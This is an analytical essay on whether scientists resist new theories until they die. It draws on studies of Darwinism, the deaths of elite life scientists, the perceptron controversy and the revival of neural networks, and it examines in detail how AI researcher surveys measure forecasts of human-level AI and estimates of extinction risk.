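If Planck was right, older scientists should be slower to accept new theories. David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond published the best-known test of this in 1978, under the title *Planck's Principle*. They used the writings of several dozen British scientists who were already adults when Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859 to work out whether each had accepted by 1869 that species evolve. About three-quarters had. Those who still rejected evolution were roughly ten years older on average, but age accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in who accepted it. Ages varied much more within each group than between the two averages, so plenty of older scientists accepted evolution and some younger ones did not.

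The people in the sample had formed their views before the book came out, so nearly all who accepted its ideas had changed their minds. Deaths and new arrivals cannot explain a shift of that size in ten years among the same people. An article in Hektoen International, a journal of medicine and the humanities, goes further, suggesting that age does not affect the acceptance of new ideas at all and quoting the philosopher Brad Wray's verdict that Planck's principle is a myth. That claim is too strong for the Darwin study, which found that age had a small effect.

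Larson, writing on the reception of Darwinism, points out that the word could mean either that species descend from earlier species or that natural selection is what changes them. By 1868 the idea of descent was well on its way to replacing special creation among scientists, but they viewed natural selection quite differently. Whether a zoologist who accepted descent but doubted selection counts as a convert or a holdout therefore depends on which idea is meant.

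Doubts about natural selection were also reasonable at the time. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin argued that if offspring blend their parents' traits, a useful new variation will be diluted in each generation until it disappears. The argument was sound, given what most people then believed about heredity. It no longer held once biologists learned that genes pass from parent to offspring without blending.

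Later tests had mixed results. Sobchuk and Beheim (2025), in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, cite a study in which older geologists adopted plate tectonics (the theory that the Earth's surface consists of moving plates) sooner than younger ones, probably because their secure jobs made it safer to hold unorthodox views. In biomedicine, by contrast, *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* analysed the text of nearly all articles published since 1946 and found that younger researchers built on recent ideas more often. Teams with a young first author and an experienced last author were the most likely to try newer ideas. Steimer, in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, reports that younger scientists more often replace established ideas, while older ones make new connections between existing work.

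The biomedical studies measure what researchers work on, which is a poor guide to what they believe. A 60-year-old researcher may be convinced by a new technique but leave it to her students because she would need three years to learn it. Job prospects may also lead a 30-year-old to adopt the technique despite private doubts.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Planck's principle is often shortened to "science advances one funeral at a time". *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested it using the deaths of elite life scientists in the United States. From a list of 12,935, the study identified the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their median age at death was 61.

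To find each scientist's subfields, they started from papers the scientist had published in the last five years of life and used an algorithm to find other papers with similar keywords, titles and abstracts. This gave 3,076 subfields whose star had died. They matched these with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars were still alive, and compared how the two sets changed after each death. The comparison removes trends that affected both sets, such as the general growth of science.

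Total publications in the bereaved subfields rose by about 5 per cent relative to the others, which could be chance. Underneath, there were two large changes in opposite directions. Papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7 per cent, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. After five years the second change had fully made up for the first. (Sobchuk and Beheim summarise the result as a collapse of the stars' subfields, which is true only of the part that their collaborators produced.)

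The additional papers were unusually good, at least as measured by citations. The number of papers that ended up in the most cited 1 per cent for their year rose by about 38 per cent, while the number in the least cited quarter did not rise. The additional papers dealt with the subfield's central questions but relied more on ideas from outside it and were less likely to cite the star.

This looks like strong support for Planck, and Azoulay and colleagues say that it lends credence to his remark. Several details fit his account badly, though:

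- The newcomers were mostly established scientists from other subfields. Only about 1 per cent of the papers in the subfields came from people publishing for the first time, so a new generation had not grown up with the new ideas.
- The new work did not, for the most part, overturn what the subfield believed. On a measure of how far later papers stop citing a paper's predecessors, the newcomers' contributions were not radically disruptive.
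- Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young. When the star was old, the death made little difference, although on Planck's account the oldest opponents should be the greatest obstacle.

Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders had stayed away mainly because they were reluctant to challenge someone so eminent. Few of the 452 stars were in a position to block rivals' grants or papers. In the five years before their deaths, only three sat on the panels that assess grant applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, and only three edited journals. After the death of a star in the more cited half, outsiders' papers rose by about 13 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the less cited half.

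A star's collaborators could still act as gatekeepers. In the subfields of the more eminent stars, outsiders' papers increased by about 14 per cent where relatively few of the star's collaborators had sat on NIH panels, but did not increase where more of them had. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result, because subfields with well-connected collaborators may differ in other ways.

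The study did not measure what scientists believed, so it cannot show whether a star rejected the outsiders' ideas, or whether the outsiders had held those ideas for years before they thought it worth entering the field. A dominant scientist can therefore make a field look more united than it is without persuading any colleagues. An anonymous survey would detect this hidden disagreement, which a count of publications would miss.

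Sobchuk and Beheim argue that studies of Planck's principle conflict partly because some cover only arrivals and others only departures. They divide any change in a group's average into the parts due to people entering, people leaving and people changing. They applied this method to 23,162 works of fiction by 6,177 authors, published between 1850 and 1940, and found that turnover changed what novels were about more than individual change did. Novelists do not have to give up a subject when the evidence goes against it, so the balance could well be different in science.

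### Measuring consensus from citations

The sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman proposed a way to measure agreement from the scientific literature itself in *The Temporal Structure of Scientific Consensus Formation* (2010). Their idea is that researchers who disagree about a claim tend to cite their own side, and that this pattern fades once the claim is settled. The method has four steps:

1. Collect the papers on one claim, such as whether smoking causes cancer, and build a network in which each paper is a point and each citation is a line between two points.
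2. Have an algorithm divide the network into communities, which are groups of papers with many citations among themselves and few to the rest.
3. Calculate how sharply the network divides, using a score called modularity.
4. Repeat this for successive periods and follow the score as the literature grows.

Modularity compares the citations inside communities with the number that would fall there by chance:

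> modularity = sum over communities of (share of citations inside the community − (share of all citation ends in the community)²)

Each citation has two ends, the citing paper and the cited paper. Suppose a literature has two communities of equal size, each with half of these ends. If 90 per cent of citations are between papers in the same community, the score is 0.9 − (0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.4. At 60 per cent the score is 0.1, and at 50 per cent it is zero, because the division into communities then has no bearing on who cites whom.

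Large literatures split into specialities even when nobody disagrees, which raises the score. Shwed and Bearman therefore adjust the score for the size of the network, and they treat a falling adjusted score in a growing literature as a sign of consensus. They first tried the method on claims that scientists had already settled, including that smoking causes cancer and that coffee does not. They then applied it to whether mobile phones cause cancer and whether vaccines cause autism.

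The measure counts a citation the same whether the author agrees with the cited paper or attacks it. It can therefore make two camps that constantly argue with each other look united, or two groups that agree but use different methods look divided.

A worse problem for the question of a hardened minority is that the method can barely detect a small group that has stayed outside the agreement, though it can show that a field is no longer evenly divided. Suppose that sceptics account for 2 per cent of a literature, cite only each other and are cited by no one else. Although they are completely isolated, dividing the network into sceptics and everyone else gives a score of only 0.04. Two equal camps that ignored each other completely would score 0.5. The method also misses sceptics who have stopped publishing on the subject, or who only ever wrote about it in newspapers.

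This approach would also be hard to apply to most disputes about AI, because it needs a body of research about one claim. Thousands of papers address whether a particular method works, but few machine-learning papers take any position on whether AI will be able to do most jobs by 2050.

*La revanche des neurones* ("The revenge of the neurons", 2018), by Dominique Cardon, Jean-Philippe Cointet and Antoine Mazières, is the closest use of such methods on AI research. It links authors whom later papers cite together, and the resulting map shows two largely separate traditions. Researchers in symbolic AI write knowledge and rules of reasoning into a program, while those in connectionism train neural networks, which are networks of simple connected units, on examples. The map shows who belonged to which tradition and how their influence changed, but unlike Shwed and Bearman's score, it does not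 measure agreement on a claim.

### The perceptron controversy

Researchers in the two traditions first clashed over the perceptron, a simple neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented in 1958 at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. When it makes a mistake during training, a rule adjusts the weights. Rosenblatt and the press made large claims for it.

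Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who favoured the symbolic approach, set out to show what perceptrons could not do. Their book *Perceptrons* appeared in 1969. A simple example of such a limit is a perceptron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that should answer "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. The perceptron has to meet four conditions:

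- Neither input is 1, so the answer is "no": 0 ≤ *t*
- Only the first is 1, so the answer is "yes": *a* > *t*
- Only the second is 1, so the answer is "yes": *b* > *t*
- Both are 1, so the answer is "no": *a* + *b* ≤ *t*

The second and third conditions make *a* + *b* greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t* because *t* is not negative. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no choice of weights will work, however long the training lasts.

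The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed people from both sides for *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), and he disputes the often-told story that this kind of proof ended research on neural networks. Researchers in the 1960s already knew that a network with an additional layer of units could solve such problems, but they lacked a good method for training one. Minsky and Papert's proofs covered networks with a single trainable layer. Their view that extending the work to more layers would be sterile was an intuitive judgement, but many people later treated it as something the book had proved.

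The resistance therefore rested on sound mathematics, a guess about the future, and competition for money, since Minsky and Papert thought perceptrons were drawing funds and talent away from better work. Researchers left neural networks because they had failed to train networks with several layers, while symbolic programs were producing results and attracting military research funding. Bernard Widrow at Stanford University moved to signal processing, and a group at the Stanford Research Institute turned to symbolic AI. Most of the shift came from people already in the field changing their minds, or at least their line of work. Rosenblatt did not give up, but he died in a boating accident in 1971, at 43.

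During the 1970s the holdouts were the few researchers who kept working on neural networks, among them Stephen Grossberg, Teuvo Kohonen and Shun-ichi Amari. Interest returned in the 1980s, especially after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in 1986 that a method called backpropagation could train networks with several layers. The method works backwards from an error in the output to calculate how much each connection contributed.

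Many of the people behind the revival came from outside AI. Rumelhart was a psychologist, and John Hopfield, whose 1982 paper drew physicists into the subject, was a physicist. Olazaran's interviews are not enough to calculate their share, but newcomers clearly played a large part. In Azoulay and colleagues' study, outsiders played a similar part in subfields whose leading scientist had died.

In an expanded edition of *Perceptrons* in 1988, Minsky and Papert argued that little of importance had changed since 1969, and that success on small problems did not show that the new methods would work on large ones. Keeping their old view after the discovery of what had been missing in 1969 looks like hardening. But nobody had yet shown that the networks would scale, and the evidence took more than two decades to become overwhelming.

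### The return of neural networks

Neural networks fell out of favour again in the 1990s. This time the doubters were researchers who also trained systems on data, particularly in machine learning and computer vision. Many preferred support vector machines, which look for the boundary that best separates two classes of examples. Training one always leads to the best solution for the data and settings, whereas training a neural network can end in a mediocre one. Networks were also hard to interpret, and in computer vision they usually did no better than systems that looked for features experts had designed by hand.

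In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, their supervisor at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network in the annual ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A program made an error if the correct category was not among its five best guesses. Their network had an error rate of 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the best competing team's.

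Cardon and colleagues describe how the result shocked vision researchers when it was presented at a conference in Florence that autumn. Some objected that the winning system was a black box that explained nothing about vision. The objection was fair but gave no reason to doubt the score. Within about two years, nearly all the teams in the contest were using similar networks.

Two years is much too short for a new generation to replace the old one, so established researchers must have switched. The contest was unusually well suited to persuading them. They had accepted it as a fair measure before the result was known, the organisers kept the answers to the test images secret, and anyone with suitable hardware could train a similar network and check the result without taking Hinton's word for it.

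Newcomers mattered more later, when the field grew quickly and students learned neural networks from the start. It is hard to tell how many older researchers changed their beliefs as well as their tools, because anyone who wanted to stay competitive had to adopt neural networks. Some have publicly described changing their minds, but they are not a random sample.

The roles Planck gave to older and younger scientists were also partly reversed. Hinton was 64 and had defended neural networks since the 1970s. The type of network that won the contest dated from the 1980s, and the changes since then were in the amount of data and the speed of the processors. The winning paper had a young first author and an experienced last author, the combination that *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* found most open to new ideas in biomedicine.

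### Holdouts who were right or partly right

Hinton and the others who kept working on neural networks would have looked like a hardened minority in any survey from the 1970s or around 2000. The early supporters of continental drift would have looked like one in their time too. *What kind of revolution occurred in geology* recounts how most geologists scorned Alfred Wegener's idea that the continents had moved, while a few scientists, almost all from the southern hemisphere, took it seriously. The profession accepted the idea almost overnight in the mid-1960s.

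For forty years the minority was right that continents move, but the majority had reasonable grounds for doubt. Wegener could not name a force strong enough to push continents through the ocean floor, and his critics were right that they do not plough through it. In plate tectonics, the theory that geologists eventually accepted, the ocean floor moves too. The new evidence came largely from surveys of the sea bed that were not available in the 1920s.

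Sometimes a dispute ends without either side winning. Martin Rudwick's *The Great Devonian Controversy* (1985) reconstructs one such case almost month by month. In the 1830s Henry De la Beche reported fossil plants in Devon rocks that he took to be far older than any coal. Roderick Murchison insisted that rocks with such plants had to be younger, and that there must be a gap in the sequence beneath them. Murchison was right that the rocks were younger, and De la Beche was right that there was no gap. The rocks below belonged to a period that neither had recognised at first, now called the Devonian. About a dozen leading geologists converged on this answer. Only a couple of marginal figures held out, and they disagreed with each other. An observer who had sorted everyone into two camps in 1835 would have struggled to say afterwards which of them had changed their minds.

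An example from AI is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who compared the field to alchemy in a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. He argued that human intelligence depends on practical know-how that nobody can write down as rules, so symbolic programs would not achieve it. In the same year Herbert Simon, one of the founders of symbolic AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Dreyfus was right to reject that forecast, and the systems that eventually succeeded at recognising images and using language learned from examples instead of following hand-written rules. But he was too dismissive of computer chess, and in 1967 he lost a game to a program written at MIT, though the loss had little bearing on his main argument.

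## Repeated surveys of AI researchers

The earliest polls of AI researchers were small, and several took place at conferences. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom reviewed a number of them in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016). In one, held at a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41 per cent of those who voted said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence.

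Müller and Bostrom ran a poll in 2012 and 2013. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and asked by what years the chance of it existing would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. Of the 549 people they invited, 170 answered, and the median year for a 50 per cent chance was 2040. About two-thirds of the answers came from participants in two specialised conferences, one of them on artificial general intelligence (AGI). People who attend an AGI conference probably expect AGI sooner than most of their colleagues.

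### Four surveys between 2016 and 2024

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, began a larger series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in 2016. It writes to everyone it can reach who published in certain leading conferences or journals in the previous year. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) states that almost all the questions in the 2023 wave were identical to those in 2016 and 2022.

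Two of the questions are about human-level performance, and each respondent sees only one. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) now means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is far more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's definition. Full automation of labour (FAOL) means that machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents are supposed to consider what is feasible, even if nobody adopts it, and to ignore tasks such as jury service where being human is itself an advantage. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi calls HLMI a very high bar because it covers all tasks, not just intellectual ones.

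The last two columns show the year in which the combined forecast reaches a 50 per cent chance.

| Survey date | Venues | Invited | Responses | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2016 | 2 | 1,634 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2138 |
| Mid-2022 | 2 | About 4,270 | 738 (17%) | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 6 | About 20,000 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 6 | 19,874 | 2,052 (10%) | 2042 | 2098 |

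AI Impacts published the 2024 results only in September 2026, under the heading *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The table gives 2,052 rather than 1,580 because AI Impacts later removed people it had invited by mistake. The other figures for the 2024 survey come from Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site.

The predicted date for HLMI barely moved between 2016 and 2022, although language models improved enormously in those years. It then came forward by 12 or 13 years in little more than a year, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and had come forward another five years by the end of 2024. Taken at face value, this supports the claim that most experts respond to evidence, though they responded late and then suddenly, as Carlini did. The predicted date for FAOL moved 26 years further into the future before it started to come forward.

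Descriptions of these changes can make them sound larger than they were. *2022 AI expert survey results*, an early summary of that year's wave, described the wait for HLMI as about eight years shorter than in 2016, down from 45 years to 37. Six of those eight years had passed between the surveys. Portfolio likewise reports that the wait shrank from 45 years to 18 between 2016 and 2024. Eight of those 27 years had passed, and the other 19 reflect a change in the expected date.

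Asking respondents for a number of years can also create the opposite illusion. Someone who answered "40 years" in both 2016 and 2024 moved their date from 2056 to 2064, perhaps without thinking about it.

The latest answers predate GPT-5 and everything since, so they cannot show how researchers reacted to the systems of 2025 and 2026.

### The gap between tasks and occupations

In 2024 the date for FAOL was 56 years later than the date for HLMI. This gap is somewhat larger than the biggest change in either date between waves, when the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier from 2022 to 2023. The gap is hard to make sense of, because an occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI.

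AI Impacts assigned each respondent to one question or the other at random, so no individual contradicted themselves. The two groups should therefore have held much the same views, and the difference must come from the questions. In 2023, respondents asked for the probability of reaching the milestone within 20 years gave a median answer of 30 per cent for HLMI and 2 per cent for FAOL.

According to Portfolio, AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large, but thinks the definitions and the way the questions were asked may account for part of it. The order of the questions is one plausible cause. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could replace particular workers, such as surgeons and truck drivers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date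 than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract. The word "task" may also make machine-learning researchers think of the benchmarks they work on, where progress has been fast.

The format of the question also affects the answers. Half the respondents gave the year by which a milestone would have a certain probability, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen by a certain year. The two formats should produce the same forecasts, but *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data, found that they did not. The median respondent in the first group gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance within 20 years, while the second group's median did not reach 50 per cent until 40 years. For the job of retail salesperson, the second group's median was a 50 per cent chance by 2043, while about 85 per cent of the first group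 gave a 50 per cent chance by an earlier date.

These effects are larger than most differences between the sides in the denialism debate. If we define a sceptic about future progress as someone who gives full automation less than a 5 per cent chance within 20 years, then more than half of the researchers in 2023 were sceptics based on the occupation question, but only between 15 and 50 per cent were based on the task question. A writer could therefore present the same profession as mostly sceptical or mostly not. Adamczewski found evidence that the results of the task question (HLMI) have been reported far more widely.

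AI Impacts kept the wording almost constant, so wording effects cannot easily explain why both dates moved earlier after 2022. But because wording affects the answers, it is unwise to treat any one date as what researchers believe.

### How thousands of answers become one date

Each respondent gives three points, such as the years by which they think HLMI has a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of arriving. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's points to get a probability for every year, then averages these probabilities across respondents. The published date is the year in which that average reaches 50 per cent.

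The curve is a gamma distribution, which has only two adjustable numbers and so cannot always pass through three points. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent gave a 90 per cent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 per cent, which reduced the respondent's doubt from one in ten to one in 5,000. Such errors make little difference to the combined date, but they would matter to anyone using the curves to study individual sceptics.

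Averaging has larger effects. Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 5, 15, 35, 95 and 100 per cent. The average is 50 per cent, so 2047 becomes the headline date, even though the median is 35 per cent and three of the five think HLMI will probably not arrive by then.

The average also hardly moves when people with very low estimates change their minds. Adamczewski compares a pair of forecasts of 1 and 10 per cent with a pair of 0.1 and 10 per cent. The averages are 5.5 and 5.05 per cent, even though one forecaster's odds differ by a factor of ten. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead gives about 3.2 and 1.0 per cent. This method does not work on the ESPAI data, because many of the fitted curves are so close to 0 or 100 per cent that they would determine the whole result.

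Adamczewski's own method uses curves that pass through all three points, takes the median instead of the average, and combines the answers about tasks and occupations. The table shows the year in which each forecast reaches the stated probability under his method and under the original one.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
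| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

He is only moderately confident that the two questions should be combined, and has very little confidence that the median is better than the average. He most strongly recommends showing how much the respondents disagree. In his combined estimates, a quarter of the experts gave full automation less than a 1 per cent chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60 per cent.

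His rerun of the original method on the same answers gives 2110 for FAOL, whereas the 2023 paper gives 2116, so details of the analysis can apparently move that date by six years. He also wrote that AI Impacts planned to use his code for later waves. This need not have changed the results, because the code can also reproduce the older method. But a five-year fall like the one from 2047 to 2042 is meaningful only if AI Impacts calculated both dates in the same way.

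### Danger and the preferred pace

ESPAI also includes a question on the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer to the general version of this question was 5 per cent in 2023 and 10 per cent in 2024.

The average rose much less than this apparent doubling of concern suggests. Kauk (2026) recalculated the 2023 figures in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* to compare researchers with language models, and found an average of 16.2 per cent among 1,321 answers. Portfolio gives 18.3 per cent for 2024.

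The median can jump like this because people tend to answer in round numbers. Suppose 49 of 100 researchers answer 10 per cent or more and the other 51 answer 5 per cent or less, with several at exactly 5. The median is 5. If two of those who said 5 now say 10, the median becomes 10, while the average rises by only a tenth of a percentage point. The 2024 result was close to the point where a few changed answers would move the median. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a risk of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. In 2023 the share giving at least 10 per cent was between a third and a half, depending on the question, according to AI Impacts.

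Press coverage has tended to hide the disagreement. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes January 2024 headlines reporting that researchers see a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. The middle 90 per cent of the answers Kauk analysed ran from 0 to 70 per cent. The question also covered outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future.

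Researchers do not broadly agree about the danger, so there is no consensus for a small minority to hold out against. Nearly half of the researchers in 2024 put the risk below 10 per cent. Many of them would not ordinarily count as sceptics, because a 5 per cent chance of extinction is a very serious risk. At least one in twenty gave 0 per cent in 2023, the closest answer to outright rejection.

Researchers who take the risk seriously disagree about what to do about it. AI Impacts asked which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In 2024, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current pace and 34 per cent a slower one. The share who wanted a much slower pace rose from 5 to 9 per cent. They agreed more about safety research, and 72 per cent wanted more or much more of it.

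More respondents worried about nearer-term harms. Asked about the next thirty years, 83 per cent said that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. A researcher who doubts the extinction scenario may therefore still be quite worried about AI for other reasons.

### Who was invited

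The first two ESPAI waves surveyed authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The 2023 wave, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), added three other conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR. AAAI and IJCAI cover AI more broadly, including planning and logical reasoning.

The largest fall in the HLMI date therefore coincided with a large change in the sample. The clearest way to check whether the change contributed to the fall would be to compare the 2022 answers with those of only the NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2023. AI Impacts reports that widening the sample made little difference to the answers on extinction, which is reassuring but doesn't show whether it affected the HLMI date. The widening cannot explain the later fall from 2047 to 2042, because the 2023 and 2024 waves used the same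 six venues.

The sample has also been losing researchers from the companies that build the most advanced systems. Those companies publish less and less at the venues ESPAI draws on, so AI Impacts thinks their staff are probably underrepresented. These staff have seen systems that nobody outside has, but their careers, and often their shares, depend on AI's success. If they expect HLMI earlier than academics do, losing them from the sample would make the combined date later, and the true fall would be larger than the measured one.

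Selection can also work in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. This bias would affect every wave, so it gives more reason to doubt the forecast dates than to doubt that they moved earlier.

Even a perfect sample of authors could not separate turnover from individual changes of mind, which takes a panel.

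### Who answered

Nine out of ten people whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not respond. Without any assumptions about them, the survey says very little about the whole group. If r is the response rate and s is the share of respondents who hold a view, the share of everyone invited who hold it must lie between two limits:

> lowest = r × s
>
> highest = r × s + (1 − r)

With a response rate (r) of 10 per cent and 51 per cent of respondents (s) seeing at least a 10 per cent risk of extinction or similar disempowerment, the share of all researchers who see a risk that high could be anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent. It would be 5 per cent if no non-respondents see such a risk and 95 per cent if they all do.

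Neither extreme is credible, so a more useful approach is to ask how unequal the response rates would have to be to change the conclusion. If people who see a risk of at least 10 per cent are k times as likely to answer as other people, then

> true odds = odds among respondents ÷ k

The more concerned researchers make up 51 per cent of respondents. If they were twice as likely to answer as the others, their true share would be 34 per cent. If they were five times as likely, it would be 17 per cent, and at ten times it would be 9 per cent. Moderate response bias would mean that they are a large minority rather than a bare majority, but only extreme bias would mean that their view is rare.

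AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, which mostly discusses the 2023 wave, gives several reasons to think that the bias is not extreme:

- The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Only about 15 per cent of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and extinction did not appear until the third page.
- Of those who answered at least one question, 95 per cent reached the end, so few can have left in protest at the questions about extinction.
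- Most groups whose details AI Impacts could look up responded at similar rates. The main exceptions were women, who responded at 66 per cent of the overall rate, and people who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia, at 84 per cent.
- Respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk, 5 per cent, as everyone else.

Equal response rates between demographic groups don't show that sceptics and believers responded equally, because two researchers of the same sex, country and employer can hold opposite opinions about AI. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited, so their low response rate cannot have changed the totals much. People who studied in Asia expected HLMI earlier and gave higher estimates of risk, so a sample with more of them would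 have looked less sceptical.

The result for people who had thought little about AI risk is stronger evidence. The median stays at 5 per cent when AI Impacts leaves out everyone with even a moderate interest in the subject, so campaigners cannot have produced that figure by answering in large numbers.

It is less helpful on whether the survey misses committed sceptics. A researcher who thinks that forecasting HLMI is meaningless, or that AI Impacts has an agenda, has a good reason to ignore the invitation, much as Bender declined Mollick's request to test AI products. AI Impacts knows of a few people who did not take part because of their views. A tiny informal poll suggested that such people might make up around 10 per cent of non-respondents, though AI Impacts thinks this unlikely.

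Even that number would be only 9 per cent of everyone invited in 2024, so its effect would be modest. If all of them saw a risk below 10 per cent and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the share who saw a higher risk would fall from 51 to about 46 per cent. But the effect on an estimate of the most determined sceptics could be much greater. If they are a few per cent of the field, a survey that loses most of them could miss the group whose size is in dispute.

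Bias that stays the same from one wave to the next distorts the measured level of opinion more than the trend. A commenter in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a discussion of the 2023 results, similarly argued that non-response distorts comparisons between questions less than the figures themselves. But the response rate has fallen in every wave, from 21 to 10 per cent, and the people who still answer may differ from those who have stopped. Suppose 40 per cent of researchers always see a risk of at least 10 per cent. If everyone is equally likely to respond, the survey finds 40 per cent. If concerned researchers then become one and a half times as likely to respond as the others, it finds 50 per cent, and the median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent even though nobody has changed their mind.

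A lower response rate is not in itself evidence of more bias. The FAQ cites an analysis of 199 surveys that would predict a response rate of about 10 per cent for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people.

### The size of the "never" group

A combined forecast date is a poor guide to the views of the most sceptical researchers. It can become earlier because everyone becomes a little less doubtful, or because most people change their minds a great deal while a few do not change theirs. Critics of AI sceptics describe the second pattern, which can be seen only in the individual answers.

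ESPAI respondents type numbers into text boxes, so those who think that something will never happen have to enter a very long wait or a probability of zero. Some seem to have done so. In 2023, the median wait for a 50 per cent chance of FAOL was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years, which a few enormous answers must have produced.

Adamczewski's tables give a rough idea of the size of this group:

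- Among those who gave a number of years, about 15 per cent put a 50 per cent chance of HLMI at least 50 years away, in 2073 or later. For FAOL, about 15 per cent put it at least 200 years away.
- Among those who gave a probability, at least 15 per cent gave HLMI no more than a 10 per cent chance within 40 years. At least 15 per cent gave FAOL a chance of zero within 50 years.

The average forecast for FAOL points to a similar number. It does not reach 80 per cent until 2843, more than 800 years after the survey. That could happen if a fifth of respondents thought full automation would never happen and the rest were certain it would happen by then. This is only an illustration, because half of the respondents gave no answers about dates more than 50 years away, and their later forecasts were extrapolated from fitted curves.

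Adamczewski found that respondents' probability estimates for FAOL by 2080 or 2100 formed one large cluster near zero and another near 100 per cent, so opinion looks more like two camps than a consensus with a few dissenters. Some of that split may come from the two question formats. He found no such split for HLMI, where estimates were more evenly spread.

A literal zero would be a sign of hardening, because under Bayes' rule someone who starts at zero stays there whatever evidence they see. Multiplying zero odds by any likelihood ratio still gives zero. But most people who type "0" into a survey probably mean that the chance is negligible. A follow-up question that allowed answers such as 0.01 per cent would help to separate them from people who mean "impossible".

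It is much harder to tell whether the group has shrunk. In the 2006 conference poll, 41 per cent answered "never". In Müller and Bostrom's poll, 4 per cent said the chance of high-level machine intelligence would never reach 50 per cent, and 16 per cent said it would never reach 90 per cent. In a poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, 3.9 per cent said AGI cannot be built. The figures of 41, 4 and 3.9 per cent look like a large group of doubters shrinking to a hard core.

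But the questions were very different. The 2006 question covered every aspect of human intelligence, so someone who thinks a machine could never have feelings should have answered "never", yet could still have expected machines to do most jobs by 2040. The respondents also differed, and Müller and Bostrom had recruited many of theirs at conferences that appeal to believers. Even within a single poll, the "never" share changed by a factor of four depending on whether the question asked about a 50 or 90 per cent chance.

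ESPAI is better suited to this than any comparison between polls, because AI Impacts has asked the same questions four times. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that the anonymised 2023 answers were released, so other researchers can look beyond the headline figures. They could sensibly measure the share of respondents who give HLMI no more than a 10 per cent chance within 40 years, counting each wave separately and, for the early comparison, including only NeurIPS and ICML authors. If that share stayed near its 2023 level while the median forecast moved earlier, there would be a stable group of doubters. If the share fell along with the median, the idea of a separate group would be much less convincing.

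### Doubts about today's methods

On some questions, the sceptics are the majority. In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Asked whether scaling up current approaches, with more data and computing power, would produce AGI, 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely.

Belief in scaling had also been a minority view among researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle human language. Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 480 of them in mid-2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. Only 17 per cent agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess what share would agree, and the average guess was 47 per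 cent.

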